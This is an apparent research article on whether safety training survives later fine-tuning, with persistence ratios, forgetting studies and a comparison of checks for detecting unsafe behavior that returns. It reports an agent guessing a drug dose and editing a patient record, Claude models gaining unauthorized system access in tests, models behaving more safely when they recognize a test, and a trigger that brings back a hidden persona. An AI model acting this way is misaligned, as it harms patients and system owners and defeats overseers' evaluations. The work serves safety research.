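One task was to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin, but the instructions didn't include the new dose. The original Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and updated the record. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the dose.

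Plaut measured how much of the safety gain survived with the following ratio:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

A value of 1 means the second stage did no damage, and 0 means it left the model no safer than helpfulness training alone. The average was 0.84 at both DPO settings, and the averages for the four models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05.

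Safety and helpfulness may overlap more in these tasks than in chats about harmful requests. An agent that asks for a missing dose is both being careful and making progress towards what the user wants, so helpfulness training would be less likely to remove the behavior. Plaut could not rule out the simpler explanation that the helpfulness training was ineffective. The experiment also used only one benchmark and models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

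### Keeping some solved prompts in training

Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing safety examples into later training. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, an estimated 58% of attacks succeeded after the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions. The rate was 9% when the training data included 500 random safety examples.

Using only refusals, spread across harm categories, brought the rate to 20% with 150 examples and 8% with 500. With 500 examples, this was only slightly better than random selection. Larger amounts of safety data also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

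The 500 examples made up 2% of the training data, so a small reserved share can provide considerable protection. A learnability-driven curriculum would probably not provide that protection, because prompts that the model still answers safely would get almost no weight when the later training starts.

In GRPO, a reserved prompt has no effect while all eight rollouts are safe. But if one rollout is unsafe, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and training strongly discourages it. Using reserved prompts regularly can therefore detect and correct an unsafe behavior as soon as it starts to return.

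### What different checks can detect

A developer could retest retired prompts, test the behavior in settings that training never used, or track the absolute slope, which counts declines as well as improvements. The table shows these checks applied to four invented cases in which a model answers 2% of its chat prompts unsafely when the curriculum retires them.

| Case | Re-testing old prompts | New settings | Absolute slope on old prompts |
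|---|---|---|---|
| The chat rate rises to 15% in later training | Detects it | Only if the rate also rises there | Detects it |
| The rate with tools is 50% throughout | Misses it | Detects it if the test includes tools | Misses it |
| The chat rate is steady but would rise to 75% after fine-tuning | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The rate is 20% with a cue that nobody has tried | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

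Re-testing has to measure each behavior separately, because a behavior that accounts for 20 of 1,000 solved prompts can return completely and lower the overall safe rate by only two percentage points.

The absolute slope also depends on continued testing. Even if the developer added tool prompts to the test, the slope would miss the constant 50% rate in the second case. Learnability would detect that rate but can miss a sudden decline. If a prompt's safe rate falls from 0.98 to 0.01 between two tests, its learnability is near zero in both, but its absolute slope is large.

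Neither signal helps after the curriculum has ended. Most of the forgetting described above happened during a later stage of fine-tuning, often on data with no safety prompts. To detect it, a developer would have to keep running the tests through every stage of training.

The third case calls for a trial fine-tuning on substitute data. A developer could run one before retiring prompts and keep the fragile ones in training. Chen and colleagues used such a trial to find vulnerable examples, and the ones they identified with Llama 2 also helped protect Qwen2.5-7B. But a customer's data may change the model in ways that the substitute data does not.

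**New settings** are useful only as long as they stay out of training. Once a developer trains on a held-out test, a better score may reflect a narrow correction, as with the honeypots. It is also hard to guess which settings matter. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues gave a model a Hitler persona by training it on data paired with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Later, an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in some training runs.

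Even extensive audits can miss the settings in which a model behaves unsafely. In 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company said its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tested the models on an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted systems.

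Tests can also overstate safety if a model recognizes that it is being tested. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* warns that this could make its refusal rates higher than in real use. Adding more artificial tests might not correct this error.

### What early retirement could add

If a model answers a prompt safely 98% of the time, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one unsafe answer 15% of the time. Uniform sampling would continue to correct these answers. Sampling in proportion to learnability would make 92% fewer of these corrections, if prompts with a 50% safe rate were still sampled as often as under uniform sampling. The model might therefore remain less safe on this prompt than it would have been with more training.

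Chen and colleagues' explanation for uneven forgetting supports this concern. Their method gives more training to whichever group of examples is currently weaker, and it also reduced harmful answers from 23.1% to 12.4% after fine-tuning on entirely harmless data. But the method also trained the model to withstand small changes to its parameters, so the extra training on weak examples may account for only part of the improvement.

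Other results suggest that more training on the same prompts would help little. Zhang and colleagues' models learned fixed refusals almost perfectly and still lost them, and training on Kutasov and colleagues' largest honeypot dataset did not fix the problems in the wider audit. In these cases, changing the answers or the settings looks more promising than training on solved prompts more often.

A developer could test whether early retirement makes forgetting worse by training two copies of a model. For the first copy, the developer would retire each prompt once it reached a safe rate of 0.98, and for the second, they would keep sampling it. They would then fine-tune both copies on the same harmless data and compare how often each unsafe behavior returned, in chat and with tools. If unsafe behavior returned more often in the first copy, the curriculum would have added to the problem. Equal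 rates would point to a weakness in the safety training that both copies shared.
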